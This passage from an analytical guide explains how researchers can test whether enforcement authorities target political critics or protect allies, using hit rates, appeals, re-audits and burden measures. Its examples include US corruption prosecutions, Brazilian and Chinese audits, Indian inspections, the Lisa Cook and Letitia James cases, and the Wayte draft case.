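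A close-election study can also use hit rates, with the same formula as for strict and lenient auditors. Suppose the authority audits 6% of firms in narrowly won towns and gets 2.9 hits per 100 firms, while in narrowly lost towns it audits 9% and gets 3.2. Losing led to 3 extra audits and 0.3 extra hits per 100 firms, so only 10% of the extra audits succeeded, against 48% of the audits in narrowly won towns. That would be good evidence that the authority was auditing firms in the lost towns on weak grounds, and more direct evidence than a comparison of overall hit rates. This inference assumes that losing didn't change how honestly firms paid their tax. The county study by Cullen and colleagues suggests that it might, in which case some of the extra audits and hits would result from real evasion.

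## Checking who decides whether a violation was found

Every test so far relies on the recorded hits being correct. But the authority that chooses the targets usually also writes up the findings, and officials who opened an audit for political reasons may want it to find a violation.

### What biased findings do to a hit rate

Let h be the share of a group's audits that would end in a violation if the auditors were perfectly accurate. Let s be the share of real violations that the auditors record, and f the share of clean audits in which they record a violation anyway. Then

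recorded hit rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

In the invented records, the authority found violations in 50% of its 400 audits of non-critics and 30% of its 120 audits of critics. Suppose those figures are accurate, but the auditors then feel pressure to justify the audits of critics and falsely record violations in 24 of the 84 that found none. The critics' recorded hit rate rises to 50% (60 of 120) and the gap disappears. The gap would also disappear if the auditors were honest about critics but overlooked 40% of the violations by non-critics, perhaps because many non-critics are friends of the government.

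Biased findings can also create a gap in hit rates. Suppose half the audits in each group uncover a real violation, but auditors who fear accusations of persecution record only the clearest 60% of the violations they find among critics. The critics' recorded hit rate is then 30% instead of 50%, and the outcome test wrongly indicates a lower threshold for critics. The robust outcome test gives the same wrong result because the authority audits critics more often. The threshold test can't correct the error either, because it uses the same recorded hits.

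A long-running dispute over US corruption cases turns on whether prosecutors' later decisions had distorted the outcomes in this way.

### Shorter sentences for political opponents

The president appoints a US attorney to lead federal prosecutions in each of 94 districts. In 2006 it emerged that George W. Bush's administration had sought to replace nine of them. Some of the nine had investigated Republicans or declined to bring cases against Democrats, and the Justice Department's own inquiry found that partisan considerations were important in several of the removals. Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, asked whether prosecutors used their discretion to pursue political enemies or protect allies.

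Outsiders can't see the cases that prosecutors decline, so Gordon used Becker's approach and looked at how the filed cases turned out. 謝 (2010), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public corruption Prosecutions*, a set of slides about the paper, lays out the model and reproduces the main tables. Each official chooses a level of corruption, c. If an investigating agency refers the official to the prosecutor, the prosecutor weighs the cost of a case, k, against its benefits. These are c itself, because serious cases are worth more, and a political benefit, b, that depends on the official's party. The prosecutor files charges if

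c + b ≥ k, or equivalently c ≥ k − b

A biased prosecutor has a larger b for opponents than for allies. If k is 10 and b is 4 for opponents and 0 for allies, the prosecutor charges opponents whose corruption reaches 6 but allies only if theirs reaches 10. The opponents in court therefore include some milder cases than any of the allies. Since sentences rise with corruption, opponents' sentences should be shorter on average.

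Infra-marginality is a problem here too, because one party's officials may be more seriously corrupt than the other's. Gordon addressed this by comparing the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' sentences under two consecutive administrations of different parties. If the underlying difference between Democrats and Republicans stays about the same, subtracting one gap from the other removes it. Gordon also assumed the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which the robust outcome test uses.

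The data covered state and local corruption cases from 2004 to 2006 under Bush and from 1998 to 2000 under Bill Clinton. The official records didn't name the defendants. Gordon identified 83% of them by matching dates and other details to court records and news reports, then looked for ties to a political party.

| Average prison sentence | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
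| Under Bush | 28.4 months (23 defendants) | 20.1 months (84) | 8.3 months |
| Under Clinton | 12.4 months (28) | 18.9 months (49) | −6.5 months |

Under each president, the opposing party's defendants got the shorter sentences. The two gaps add up to about 15 months, Gordon's measure of total bias across both administrations (one-sided p = 0.06). The Bush gap alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

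The pattern came entirely from public employees, for whom the total was 30 months, though only eight of the Republicans charged under Bush were public employees. The raw averages for private citizens showed no sign of bias. The federal district that includes Chicago had 49 of the 184 partisan defendants and an estimated total of about 51 months, so one office may account for much of the result.

The method can't divide the total between the two administrations. But in a passage quoted by the political science blog Good Authority, Gordon notes that the partisan defendants were disproportionately Democrats under both presidents, and concludes that the sentence gaps may understate bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton. *Is justice blind?* (Davis and White, 2019) reports Gordon's speculation that Democrats, who are concentrated in cities, had easier access to opportunities for corruption.

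If Democrats' offences were also more serious, an even-handed prosecutor would obtain longer sentences for them, say by 5 months. Under Bush, Democrats' sentences were 8.3 months shorter than Republicans' when they should have been 5 months longer, which implies a bias of 13.3 months. Under Clinton, they were 6.5 months longer, so only 1.5 months would be due to bias. The two biases still add up to about 15 months.

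All of this assumes that sentencing is apolitical and that a shorter sentence means a less serious case. But prosecutors influence sentences long after they file charges.

### Plea deals and the Booker ruling

Nyhan and Rehavi tested that assumption with the larger set of corruption cases from 1993 to 2008 that they used to study the timing of charges. They could identify 1,931 defendants, 489 of whom had public ties to a party, either personally or through an associate. Of these, 289 had ties to the opposition party and 200 to the president's party. The data included nearly all of Gordon's partisan defendants.

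They also found Gordon's sentence gap, at least in the earlier years, when opponents' sentences were about 9 months shorter. But the gap arose after charging, since prosecutors had charged both sides with crimes of similar severity. The most serious charge carried a maximum sentence of 164 months for the average opponent and 159 months for the average defendant from the president's party.

Most federal cases end in a plea deal, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence. Prosecutors can ask the judge for a sentence below the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. Until 2005 judges had to follow those guidelines, so these requests were valuable. Prosecutors made them more often for the president's opponents, and defendants from the president's party were less likely to accept a plea deal.

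In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court gave judges the freedom to depart from the guidelines on their own initiative. Nyhan and Rehavi compared cases sentenced before and after the ruling. Their estimates imply the following differences:

| Opponents compared with the president's party | Before Booker | After Booker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sentence | 9.4 months shorter | 0.6 months longer |
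| Convicted without a plea deal | 18 points less often | 4 points more often |
| Prosecutors asked for a lower sentence | 15 points more often | 12 points less often |

If opponents' cases had been milder, judges with discretion should have kept giving them shorter sentences. Instead, sentences for the president's party fell by about 7 months, those for opponents rose by about 3, and the gap closed. The same thing happened among cases that prosecutors had filed before the ruling but judges sentenced after it, although these were fewer and the estimates are less precise. A change in which cases prosecutors filed is therefore an unlikely explanation.

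Nyhan and Rehavi argue that prosecutors are harder on their own side because an ambitious prosecutor needs both the party's goodwill and a reputation for fairness. A generous deal for a party colleague is public and looks like a favour. Once a politician is convicted, party leaders have good reason to keep their distance.

The last row of the table doesn't fit this account very well. Nyhan and Rehavi say the gap in plea bargaining disappeared, but their estimates imply that prosecutors' requests for lower sentences came to favour the president's own party. That could be chance, or prosecutors may have felt freer to do such favours once judges had the final say.

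### Were the cases against opponents weaker?

The Booker result is good evidence that sentence length was a poor measure of case strength, at least before 2005. Gordon's sentence gap could have arisen even if prosecutors had applied the same threshold to both parties, but whether they did is harder to say.

Nyhan and Rehavi conclude, partly from the similar severity of the charges, that prosecutors did not bring weaker cases against opponents. But prosecutors choose the charges, and one who wanted to pursue an opponent on weak evidence could still allege a serious crime. The severity of the charges therefore has some of the same weakness as the length of the sentence.

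Conviction rates are a better measure, because prosecutors must persuade a court to convict any defendant who refuses to plead guilty. Prosecutors obtained a conviction on at least one charge against 82.0% of opponents and 89.5% of defendants from the president's party. Nyhan and Rehavi treat these rates as comparable, but the standard error formula used earlier gives the 7.5-point gap a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 14 points. The true interval is wider, since the 489 defendants came from only 286 cases. If prosecutors charged opponents on weaker evidence, the outcome test would predict a lower conviction rate for them, as we see here. Opponents also faced 51% more counts on average but pleaded guilty to only 22% more. These figures don't establish a double standard, but they make Gordon's suspicion more plausible than the sentencing results alone would suggest.

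The two studies also disagree less about the Bush years than they appear to. Gordon's estimate for those years rests on 23 Republicans and is compatible with no gap, which is what Nyhan and Rehavi find after Booker. Booker came in the middle of Gordon's Bush sample, so many of those defendants were probably sentenced after it.

Neither study has data on the cases that prosecutors dropped. Davis and White looked for indirect evidence of them by counting federal corruption convictions in each state from 1976 to 2015. States had about 9% fewer convictions when their governor belonged to the president's party. Total federal criminal convictions showed no such pattern, so a general shortage of prosecutors in those states can't easily explain the difference. Prosecutors may have been sparing allies or pursuing opponents more vigorously elsewhere, but the totals can't show which because they don't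 record the defendants' parties. The effect was clear under Republican presidents, while the estimates for Democratic presidents were mostly too imprecise to support a conclusion.

### Why the timing of charges is still suspicious

A charge has a filing date whatever happens to the case afterwards, so plea deals and sentences can't distort Nyhan and Rehavi's findings on timing. Among defendants charged within 24 weeks of an election, prosecutors charged 70% of opposition defendants before the vote and 55% of defendants from the president's party. Nyhan and Rehavi also estimated that a partisan defendant's probability of coming from the opposition dropped suddenly at election day by about 50 percentage points, with a very wide 95% interval of 8 to 92 points.

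They checked several innocent explanations. Defendants without party ties showed no significant break at election day, and neither did opponents in Novembers without an election. The results were similar without cases that had reached prosecutors in the 12 weeks before an election, so a late rush of referrals from investigators is an unlikely cause. Only three of the partisan defendants were charged with crimes connected with the election.

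Prosecutors may also have gained from this behaviour. Of the 94 assistant US attorneys whose pre-election cases leaned towards opponents, 10 went on to become US attorneys, compared with 2 of the 64 whose cases leaned the other way. The numbers are small, and whatever made some prosecutors loyal to their party could have helped their careers in other ways.

In an earlier draft, Nyhan and Rehavi explain why politics might affect when charges are filed but not how the case turns out. Cases are usually confidential until prosecutors file charges, so outsiders can't tell that the charges could have been filed two months later, but they can see a failed prosecution or a lenient deal.

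The timing results support a claim of political influence over when prosecutors charged people. They don't show that the charges were unfounded.

### Inspectors who answer to politicians

Prosecutors have to bring their cases before judges, but many auditors and inspectors decide for themselves whether there was a violation. Three studies of government audits suggest that politics and personal ties can affect the findings, though all three concern audits of public bodies or public works, not of private critics.

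The cleanest evidence comes from Brazil, where state audit courts review each municipality's accounts every year. A lottery assigns the accounts to one of the court's councillors. The councillor receives a technical report from the professional staff and recommends whether to reject the accounts. Some councillors are politicians whom the governor or legislature appointed with few restrictions. Others are career officials, including substitutes whom no politician appointed.

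Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira (2016), in *Can Politicians Police Themselves?*, studied about 22,500 of these reviews in six states. Councillors rejected the accounts in about 25% of cases. Politically appointed councillors were a modest 2.3 percentage points less likely to do so than career officials. Party mattered more, since political appointees appointed by the mayor's own party were 4 points less likely to reject the accounts than those appointed by another party. They were also about 9 points less likely to do so than the unappointed substitutes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

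Because of the lottery, these gaps can't reflect differences in the mayors' honesty. In an outcome test that didn't account for who judged each case, leniency would look like a low rate of violations.

Requiring governors to choose career officials did not solve the problem. Career officials whom a governor had appointed rejected accounts 3.4 percentage points less often than unappointed ones. Governors seem to have picked the more lenient officials, since those who later won an appointment had rejected 37% of accounts while still substitutes, compared with 45% for those who never won one.

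In China, the useful variation comes from the rotation of officials. Chu, Fisman and colleagues (2021), in *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring*, examined audits of 277 city governments from 2006 to 2016. A chief auditor in each province oversees these audits, and some chief auditors were born in one of the cities they supervised. Audits of a city found 38% less questionable money when the chief auditor was born there than when someone else held the post. The number of audits stayed about the same.

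The same number of audits turned up less in chief auditors' home towns, probably because the auditors were going easy on those towns. A researcher who knew only these results might instead conclude that the auditors were investigating their home towns on weak grounds.

Chu and colleagues also consider whether officials behave better when they expect an auditor who knows the city well, but two findings suggest leniency instead. The effect was no weaker in an auditor's first year, when the audits covered spending that officials had planned before they could have known who would check it. Locally owned state companies also seemed to manipulate their earnings more when the chief auditor came from their city.

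In *Political Economy of Information Disclosure*, Cheung (2021) could compare state and national inspectors, who both check the quality of rural roads built under a national programme in India. The state inspectors work under an agency that the state's ruling party can influence. The national inspectors are mainly retired engineers from other states, and the programme's rules require the roads they inspect to be chosen at random.

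Cheung looked at 7,404 state inspections and 914 national ones in Bihar, in the year before and the year after the state election of 2015. State inspectors passed roughly two thirds of roads. Before the election, their results shifted by 7.4 percentage points in favour of areas whose representative belonged to the chief minister's party, relative to other areas. The national inspections showed no such shift. If the ruling party had simply built better roads for its supporters, the national inspectors should have noticed too. (There were too few national inspections to compare the two verdicts on the same roads, so this check is less precise than it could have been.)

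About a third of the shift came from sending more lenient inspectors to the ruling party's areas. Among substandard roads completed before the election, those in other parties' areas were 4.2 percentage points more likely to be inspected before the vote. Part of the ruling party's advantage therefore came from when bad news came out, as with the American prosecutors.

The state inspections found faults more often in other parties' areas than in the ruling party's, so an outcome test would have wrongly suggested that the other parties' areas were inspected on stronger grounds. Cheung's method can't show whether the inspectors were lenient in the ruling party's areas, harsh in the others, or both.

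### Using appeals

A researcher who doubts the findings can start by checking how many are upheld on appeal. In the earlier example, the authority recorded 60 hits in 120 audits of critics, and 24 of those hits were baseless. Suppose critics appeal 30 of the 60 findings to an independent tribunal and win 12 of the appeals, while non-critics appeal 40 of their 200 findings and win none.

If all the findings that nobody appealed are sound, the critics' hit rate falls from 50% to 40% (48 of 120). If they are as weak as those that went to appeal, it falls to 30% (36 of 120). The second assumption is probably too pessimistic in most real cases, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. But some people will pay an unjust penalty because a lawyer would cost more, so the first is probably too optimistic. The non-critics' rate stays at 50% either way, so the recorded findings had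 hidden a gap between the two groups.

It matters who hears the appeals. In the Canadian charity audits, a branch of the auditing agency reviewed the objections. An outside court is better, though it may take years and may defer to the agency on technical questions. A researcher should also compare how often critics and non-critics appeal, because critics who want publicity or have free legal help may contest findings that others would accept.

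Appeals can only correct findings against people, because nobody appeals a clean result. So they can't reveal that an authority overlooked its friends' violations.

### Repeating some of the audits

Independent re-audits can catch both kinds of error. The researcher, or an outside audit body, draws a random sample of completed audits from each group, including those that found nothing, and has a second team examine the same files. Then

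corrected hit rate = (recorded hits × share confirmed + recorded misses × share with a missed violation) / audits

Suppose a second team re-examines 30 of the 60 recorded hits among critics and confirms 18. It also re-examines 30 of the 60 recorded misses and finds no violations. The corrected hit rate for critics is (60 × 60% + 60 × 0%) / 120, or 30%. Among non-critics, the team re-examines 30 hits and confirms them all, but finds violations in 3 of 30 misses. The corrected hit rate for non-critics is (200 × 100% + 200 × 10%) / 400, or 55%. The appeals could not have revealed those missed violations. Both figures are rough because the samples are small, but re-examining 120 files is much cheaper than repeating all 520 audits.

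The second team shouldn't know what the first one found or, if possible, whose file it is. Removing names won't hide the identity of a target like the country's only opposition newspaper, so it also helps to use people whose careers don't depend on the government. Bihar's national inspectors nearly met this condition, since most had retired and came from other states. Cheung still checked whether the national inspections favoured areas held by the party then governing India, and found no sign that they did.

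Researchers also need to know who chooses and pays the second team. Cheung cites an experiment in India by Esther Duflo and colleagues, in which auditors understated pollution at the factories that chose and paid them. Assigning the auditors at random reduced the misreporting.

If the first auditors planted a document, or never asked for one that would have cleared a critic, a second team working from the same file will reach the same wrong finding, no matter who is on it. The second team therefore needs the power to collect new evidence in at least some cases.

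### Counting only confirmed hits

A stricter rule is to count a hit only when a second body, such as a court, confirms the violation. This removes the authority's unsupported findings, but it works only if both groups' cases reach the second body in the same way. If an authority takes its findings against critics to court and settles with everyone else, non-critics will have few confirmed hits however many rules they broke. In that case, the researcher could ask independent reviewers to assess a sample of the settled cases.

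The second body must also be willing to disagree. In Brazil, the full audit court votes on each councillor's recommendation, but challenging a colleague takes time and invites a challenge in return. The recommendations varied with the councillor's political ties, yet the court let almost all of them stand. In the four states for which Hidalgo and colleagues had figures, it departed from the recommendation in less than 1%, less than 2%, 3% and less than 9% of cases.

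Agreement among the people making the first decision doesn't prove that they are impartial. On courts whose political members came from a narrow range of parties, career officials rejected accounts about as rarely as politicians did. On more diverse courts, career officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to reject them. One explanation is that career officials on the less diverse courts feared reprisals from a united group of politicians.

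A powerful supervisor can reduce bias without eliminating it. In China, the departure of a city's mayor or party secretary triggers an audit supervised by the Communist Party's provincial personnel department, which outranks the audit office. Chu and colleagues' estimates imply that home-town auditors found about 49% less questionable money than other auditors in ordinary years, but only about 25% less in years with such a departure. Such supervision would help critics of the government less, since the supervisor may share the auditors' hostility.

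If no outside body has reviewed the cases, a change in the law may still provide a test, as Booker did. For example, a country might transfer the power to decide tax violations from the tax office to an independent tribunal. If the critics' hit rate then drops sharply while the non-critics' stays the same, the tax office had probably been inflating its findings against critics. It is best to compare cases that the office opened before the transfer, some of which it decided itself and some of which went to the tribunal. The office chose all of them under the old rules, so a change in how it chose targets can't explain the difference, provided the office didn't rush its weakest cases through before the transfer.

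## Recognising targeting that hit rates miss and innocent patterns they flag

An outcome test can mislead even if an independent body has confirmed every recorded violation. An authority can hurt its critics without auditing them on weak suspicion if it enforces a rule that nearly everyone breaks, searches critics' affairs more thoroughly, waits for them to incriminate themselves, or opens cases and leaves them unfinished. These methods may not lower the critics' hit rate, while some ordinary enforcement habits lower it without any political motive.

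### Rules that nearly everyone breaks

Suppose 90% of the people in an audit pool have broken some minor rule, and critics break it as often as anyone else. The authority audits 300 of 1,000 critics because of their criticism, and 100 of 10,000 non-critics by lottery. It can expect 270 hits among the critics and 90 among the non-critics, so the hit rate is 90% for both groups. The outcome test finds no sign of targeting, and the robust outcome test is inconclusive because only the audit rates differ.

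The benchmark test works better here. If 90% of non-critics break the rule, critics can't break it more than 1.11 times as often, so a difference in risk can't explain an audit rate 30 times as high. The authority could still argue that critics' violations are more serious, so the researcher should compare violations of similar size.

The dispute concerns mortgage-fraud allegations against people whom President Donald Trump regards as adversaries. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, examined the mortgages of Trump's political adversaries in 2025. The administration's accusations included one against Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump moved to fire her in August 2025, alleging that she had made false statements about two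 properties. The administration says she described homes in Michigan and Georgia as her principal residence on separate mortgage applications.

Cook denies wrongdoing and calls the allegations a pretext for removing a governor who wouldn't give in to pressure over interest rates. Her lawyers say her application for the Georgia property described it as a vacation home. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), the lawyers also cited reports that four members of Trump's cabinet and Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had submitted similar applications without any suggestion of wrongdoing.

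In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while the case continued. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook* noted that nobody had charged her with a crime. The ruling left the facts undecided, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "an open question what precisely happened here" (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026).

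Trump then set up a three-person committee to consider whether there was cause to remove Cook. He said it was his job to ensure that "the laws are faithfully executed", and the hearing was set for 14 December 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyers declined the invitation to the hearing, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined. The White House had already threatened to go ahead without her and hold a refusal against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

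The lawyers' comparison with Blanche and the cabinet members is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only five people, and the lawyers had a strong reason to choose them carefully. A researcher would draw a random sample of borrowers who had declared two principal residences within a short period and count how many the regulator had referred to prosecutors. If it had referred almost none of them but most of the adversaries with similar paperwork, that would be strong evidence of selection by politics, even if every referral were technically correct.

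Pulte reportedly looked at Blanche's mortgages too, but the Journal's sources said some officials believed he was gathering information on Blanche and others to make them pursue the adversaries faster. Looking at Blanche's records therefore doesn't by itself show that the search was even-handed. A researcher should check whose records the regulator opened and also compare how it acted on similar findings about different people.

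### Audits that continue until they find something

An auditor who examines more of a person's affairs has more chances to find an error. If each item has an independent probability q of containing a violation, an audit of k items will find at least one with probability

hit rate = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, an audit of three items has a 14% chance of a hit, and an audit of 20 items has a 64% chance. Suppose the authority examines three items for each non-critic and 20 for each critic. Critics will have a much higher hit rate even though they are equally honest, and the outcome test will suggest that the authority is harder on non-critics.

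The pursuit of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, kept changing direction. James had sued Trump for allegedly inflating the value of his properties. Pulte referred her to the Justice Department for possible mortgage fraud, and in autumn 2025 prosecutors brought charges over a property in Virginia. CBS News' *Trump official refers New York AG Letitia James for prosecution* reports that Pulte's referral did not include this property. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor held office unlawfully, which left the evidence untested. In December a grand jury refused to indict James again, according to Straight Arrow's *Trump's top housing officials attempts to prosecute NY AG Letitia James again*. In March 2026 Pulte sent prosecutors in Florida and Illinois new allegations, this time about applications for home insurance.

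James denies wrongdoing, and her lawyer calls the referrals a vendetta. The allegations moved from one property to another and then to insurance, while the target stayed the same. This may have an innocent explanation, since investigators often find one offence while looking into another, and someone who has misstated one form may have misstated others. To judge whether the pattern is unusual, a researcher would need to know how often the regulator kept looking into people with no political profile after cases against them failed.

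Researchers can remove the effect of unequal depth fairly easily if the authority keeps good records. They can count only violations of the kind that auditors suspected when opening the case, or report hits per item examined. In the example, counting only the first three items gives both groups a hit rate of 14%. Comparing the scope that auditors originally planned also helps, because an auditor who finds a problem early has good reason to examine more.

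### Critics who report themselves

Some critics break a law in protest and tell the government they have done so. Wayte, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wayte v. United States* (1985), refused to register for a possible military draft. In 1980 the president ordered men born in 1960 to register during one week in July. Wayte wrote to the president and to the Selective Service System, which ran registration, that he had not registered and never would. In a later letter he gave his home address and said he would be travelling the country to encourage resistance.

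By 1982 an estimated 674,000 of the 9 million men required to register had not done so. Selective Service had no practical way to find most of them, so it pursued only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported, a policy it called "passive enforcement". The agency warned these men by letter and eventually sent 286 names to the Justice Department. Prosecutors then wrote to them again, and an FBI agent usually visited, in what became known as the "beg" policy. Anyone who registered, however late, escaped prosecution.

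Wayte still refused to register, and was one of the first 13 men to face charges. An appeals court found that all 13 were "vocal" nonregistrants, although some had only written to the government. A Justice Department memo had predicted that the men prosecuted would tend to be vocal opponents of registration or people with religious or moral objections.

The trial judge ordered the government to hand over internal documents and to let a senior White House adviser, Edwin Meese, testify. The government refused, and the judge dismissed the charge. The appeals court reversed the dismissal, and in March 1985 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by seven votes to two.

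Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and that Wayte had shown neither. The government had treated all reported nonregistrants alike. It dropped cases against protesters who registered, ignored letters that criticised registration without admitting an offence, and prosecuted some men who had not protested publicly. Officials knew that the policy would lead to prosecutions of vocal objectors, but Wayte had to show that they chose it at least partly for that reason. Powell also rejected his free-speech claim, reasoning that passive enforcement avoided a costly search, that nonregistrants' own letters helped prove their intent, and that prosecuting well-known offenders would deter others.

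Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, objected that the Court should first have decided whether Wayte was entitled to the documents, since the government holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Marshall also thought the majority had examined the wrong decision. Wayte complained that the government had drawn up its list in a way that singled out protesters, and Marshall argued that treating the men in a "previously tainted pool" fairly could not cure that. He compared the case to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), in which city officials had refused laundry licences to Chinese owners. Nearly everyone who then broke the licensing rule was Chinese, so a court that looked only at the prosecutions would have found no discrimination.

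Hit rates can't settle this disagreement. A man who writes that he has not registered is almost certain to have broken the law, which puts him above any plausible threshold. So an outcome test among the men on the list would find no sign that the government required less suspicion of protesters. Prosecution looks much more selective if the pool is all 674,000 nonregistrants. A draft letter by a Justice Department official compared a quiet nonregistrant's chance of prosecution to that of being struck by lightning.

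It is better to check whether the authority could have found quiet violators at a reasonable cost, and what it did once it could. Selective Service later found them by matching driving-licence records with Social Security files. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Upholds Selective Prosecution of Draft Resisters* reported that by the time of the ruling the government was seeking out all eligible men who had failed to register. This supports the government's claim that passive enforcement was a stopgap. The withheld documents might have explained why officials went ahead with prosecutions before the record-matching system was ready.

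### When the investigation is the punishment

People under investigation can lose their jobs, savings or liberty before anyone has proved wrongdoing. For example, the law protecting Federal Reserve governors lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but doesn't define the term, so Governor Lisa Cook could lose office without a conviction. An authority that only wants to inflict these losses has little reason to finish its cases, and hit rates usually exclude cases without a result.

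A researcher can measure the burden directly:

burden per member = audit rate × average length of an audit

If the authority audits 4% of non-critics for six months each and 12% of critics for 30 months each, the burden is 24 months of auditing per 100 non-critics and 360 months per 100 critics. The audit rate is three times as high for critics, but the burden is 15 times as high. The same calculation works for days in detention or the value of frozen assets.

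India's Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that investigates money laundering, has faced this criticism for years. When its prosecutors oppose bail, a court can release a defendant only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the person is not guilty and is unlikely to offend while on bail. Manish Sisodia, an opposition politician and former deputy chief minister of Delhi, spent 17 months in jail before the Supreme Court granted him bail in August 2024, citing the slow progress towards a trial.

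In March 2025 the Indian government told parliament that the agency had registered 193 cases against politicians in ten years and won two convictions. In 2023 the agency had reported convictions in 24 of the 25 money-laundering trials completed by then, a count that included defendants who were not politicians. The success rate is about 1% or 96%, depending on whether unfinished cases count and whether the figure covers only politicians. Neither figure is broken down by party, so they can't be used to tell whether the agency applies a lower threshold to the opposition. The government said that the agency acts on credible evidence, regardless of political affiliation.

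In 2022 The Indian Express counted 121 prominent politicians whom the agency had investigated since Narendra Modi's government took office in 2014. Of these, 115 belonged to the opposition, compared with 14 of 26 under the previous government. The change is striking, but a benchmark comparison like this can't rule out that the new government inherited real evidence against the people it replaced.

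The newspaper's 2024 study is more revealing. It found 25 opposition politicians who had joined the ruling party or its allies while facing corruption investigations by national agencies. In 23 of the cases, the authorities had closed the investigation or let it stall. Changing party doesn't weaken the evidence against a politician, so this is a pattern we would expect from political enforcement. However, there were only two convictions in 193 cases, so stalling may also be normal for politicians who stay in opposition. A researcher should compare the defectors with politicians who faced similar allegations at the same time but did not defect.

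### Innocent reasons for a low hit rate

Prominent people attract complaints and press reports, many of them baseless. Suppose the authority opens an audit after every detailed complaint, and 20% of these audits succeed, compared with 50% of the audits it selects itself. Complaints prompt 90 of its 120 audits of critics but 40 of its 400 audits of non-critics. The overall hit rate is then 28% for critics and 47% for non-critics, although the authority treats every complaint alike.

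Comparing critics and non-critics within each source of audits removes this false alarm. But complaints can also be politically biased, since a ruling party can ask its activists to file them. In the draft cases, a Justice Department official expected men reported by other people to be vocal opponents too, presumably because neighbours knew their views. The source may even be part of the government. A prosecutor can truthfully say that a case began with a referral from Pulte, but that doesn't make the choice of target neutral. The researcher should therefore record who made each complaint, and check whether the authority follows up equally detailed complaints about critics and non-critics at the same rate.

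New rules can cause a similar problem. An authority has no past cases yet to show which warning signs matter, so it may reasonably run exploratory audits that often find nothing. If the rule concerns campaigning or foreign donations, critics may make up much of the first batch. The Canadian political-activity audits were a new programme of this kind, though their hit rates were not low under most definitions. If the authority is really exploring, non-critics audited in the same months should also have a low hit rate, and the authority should change its selection as results come in, rather than still choosing the same sort of critic after three years of clean audits.

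Critics who expect scrutiny may also comply more carefully, which changes how risk is spread among them. In the draft cases, only 16 of the 286 men whose names went to the Justice Department had been charged by March 1984, less than 6%. Some of the others were not required to register or couldn't be found, but some had registered after being warned. If a hit means a prosecution, the low hit rate partly reflects the success of the "beg" policy in getting men to register.

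To check whether caution explains a low hit rate, a researcher can compare long-standing critics with people who became critics shortly before the audit, whose tax returns mostly date from before they had reason to worry. If both groups have equally low hit rates, caution is less likely to be the reason. Caution also becomes a weaker excuse over time, because an authority looking for violations should learn that these critics keep good records and audit them less.

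### Persecution of critics or protection of allies

Suppose a researcher has ruled out these explanations and finds that the authority audits critics once their risk reaches 20%, but the government's allies only once theirs reaches 40%. The authority is persecuting critics if its threshold for ordinary people is 40%, and protecting allies if that threshold is 20%, the same as for critics. Comparing critics only with allies can't distinguish persecution from protection, because allies have the higher threshold in both cases.

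The 9% drop in corruption convictions that Davis and White found in states whose governor belonged to the president's party is ambiguous in this way. Some of their other results make political influence more plausible. The drop grew to 12% when they left out the first three years of each party's time in the White House, when many prosecutors were still the previous president's appointees. Sharing a party with the state legislature or the state's members of Congress made no clear difference. But every governor in the comparison was either aligned with the president or not, so there was no neutral baseline.

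*The Revolving Door and Regulatory Enforcement* (Egerod 2024) offers better evidence of protection. It covers 180 listed US companies that hired former members of Congress between 2004 and 2015. Egerod read the companies' annual reports to find out when the IRS had opened an audit. He then compared companies that had just hired a former member with others that did so at a different time, which avoids a comparison with companies that would never make such a hire.

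In the year after the hire, the IRS was about 15 percentage points less likely to open an audit, though this estimate is uncertain and a drop of 8 points would also fit the data. Fines fell by almost 30%, or about $1.6 million for the average company. The companies also kept about a third more in doubtful tax benefits because the three-year limit for challenging them had expired. Tax rates fell most at companies whose recruit had been well connected in Congress and served on a committee that oversees the IRS.

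Audits of the connected companies fell below their earlier level after the companies hired former politicians. This suggests that those companies gained protection, rather than that the IRS started persecuting others. Better compliance is an unlikely explanation, since the companies' tax rates fell at the same time. But the cause may not be favouritism, because Egerod argues that former politicians can make a dispute more expensive for the IRS, which has limited staff and avoids costly litigation. The audit data also depend on what companies chose to tell their shareholders.

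*Political Influence and the Internal Revenue Service* (Couch, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) compared audit rates across the 63 IRS districts in 1995, when the share of individual returns audited ranged from 0.3% in Kentucky to 2% in Nevada. After adjusting for poverty, gambling (as a sign of willingness to take risks) and IRS agents per person, it found that districts with a member on the House committee that oversees the IRS had an audit rate 0.14 percentage points lower, a difference equal to about a fifth of the average rate. A seat on the equivalent Senate committee had a similar but less certain effect.

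Couch and colleagues also found lower audit rates where Bill Clinton, then president, had won more of the vote in 1992. Where his share was ten points higher, the audit rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. The IRS could have been protecting supporters or persecuting opponents, or supporters could have complied better with tax law. The later county study did find better compliance among supporters. The committee result looks more like protection, because it compares districts that had influence over the IRS with ordinary districts. Both results come from a benchmark test on one year of data, without hit rates, and districts can differ in many ways that the test's three adjustments don't capture.

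### Adding a politically neutral group

A researcher can distinguish persecution of opponents from protection of allies by adding a group with no public ties to either the government or its opponents. The figures below are invented, and each cell gives the audit rate followed by the hit rate.

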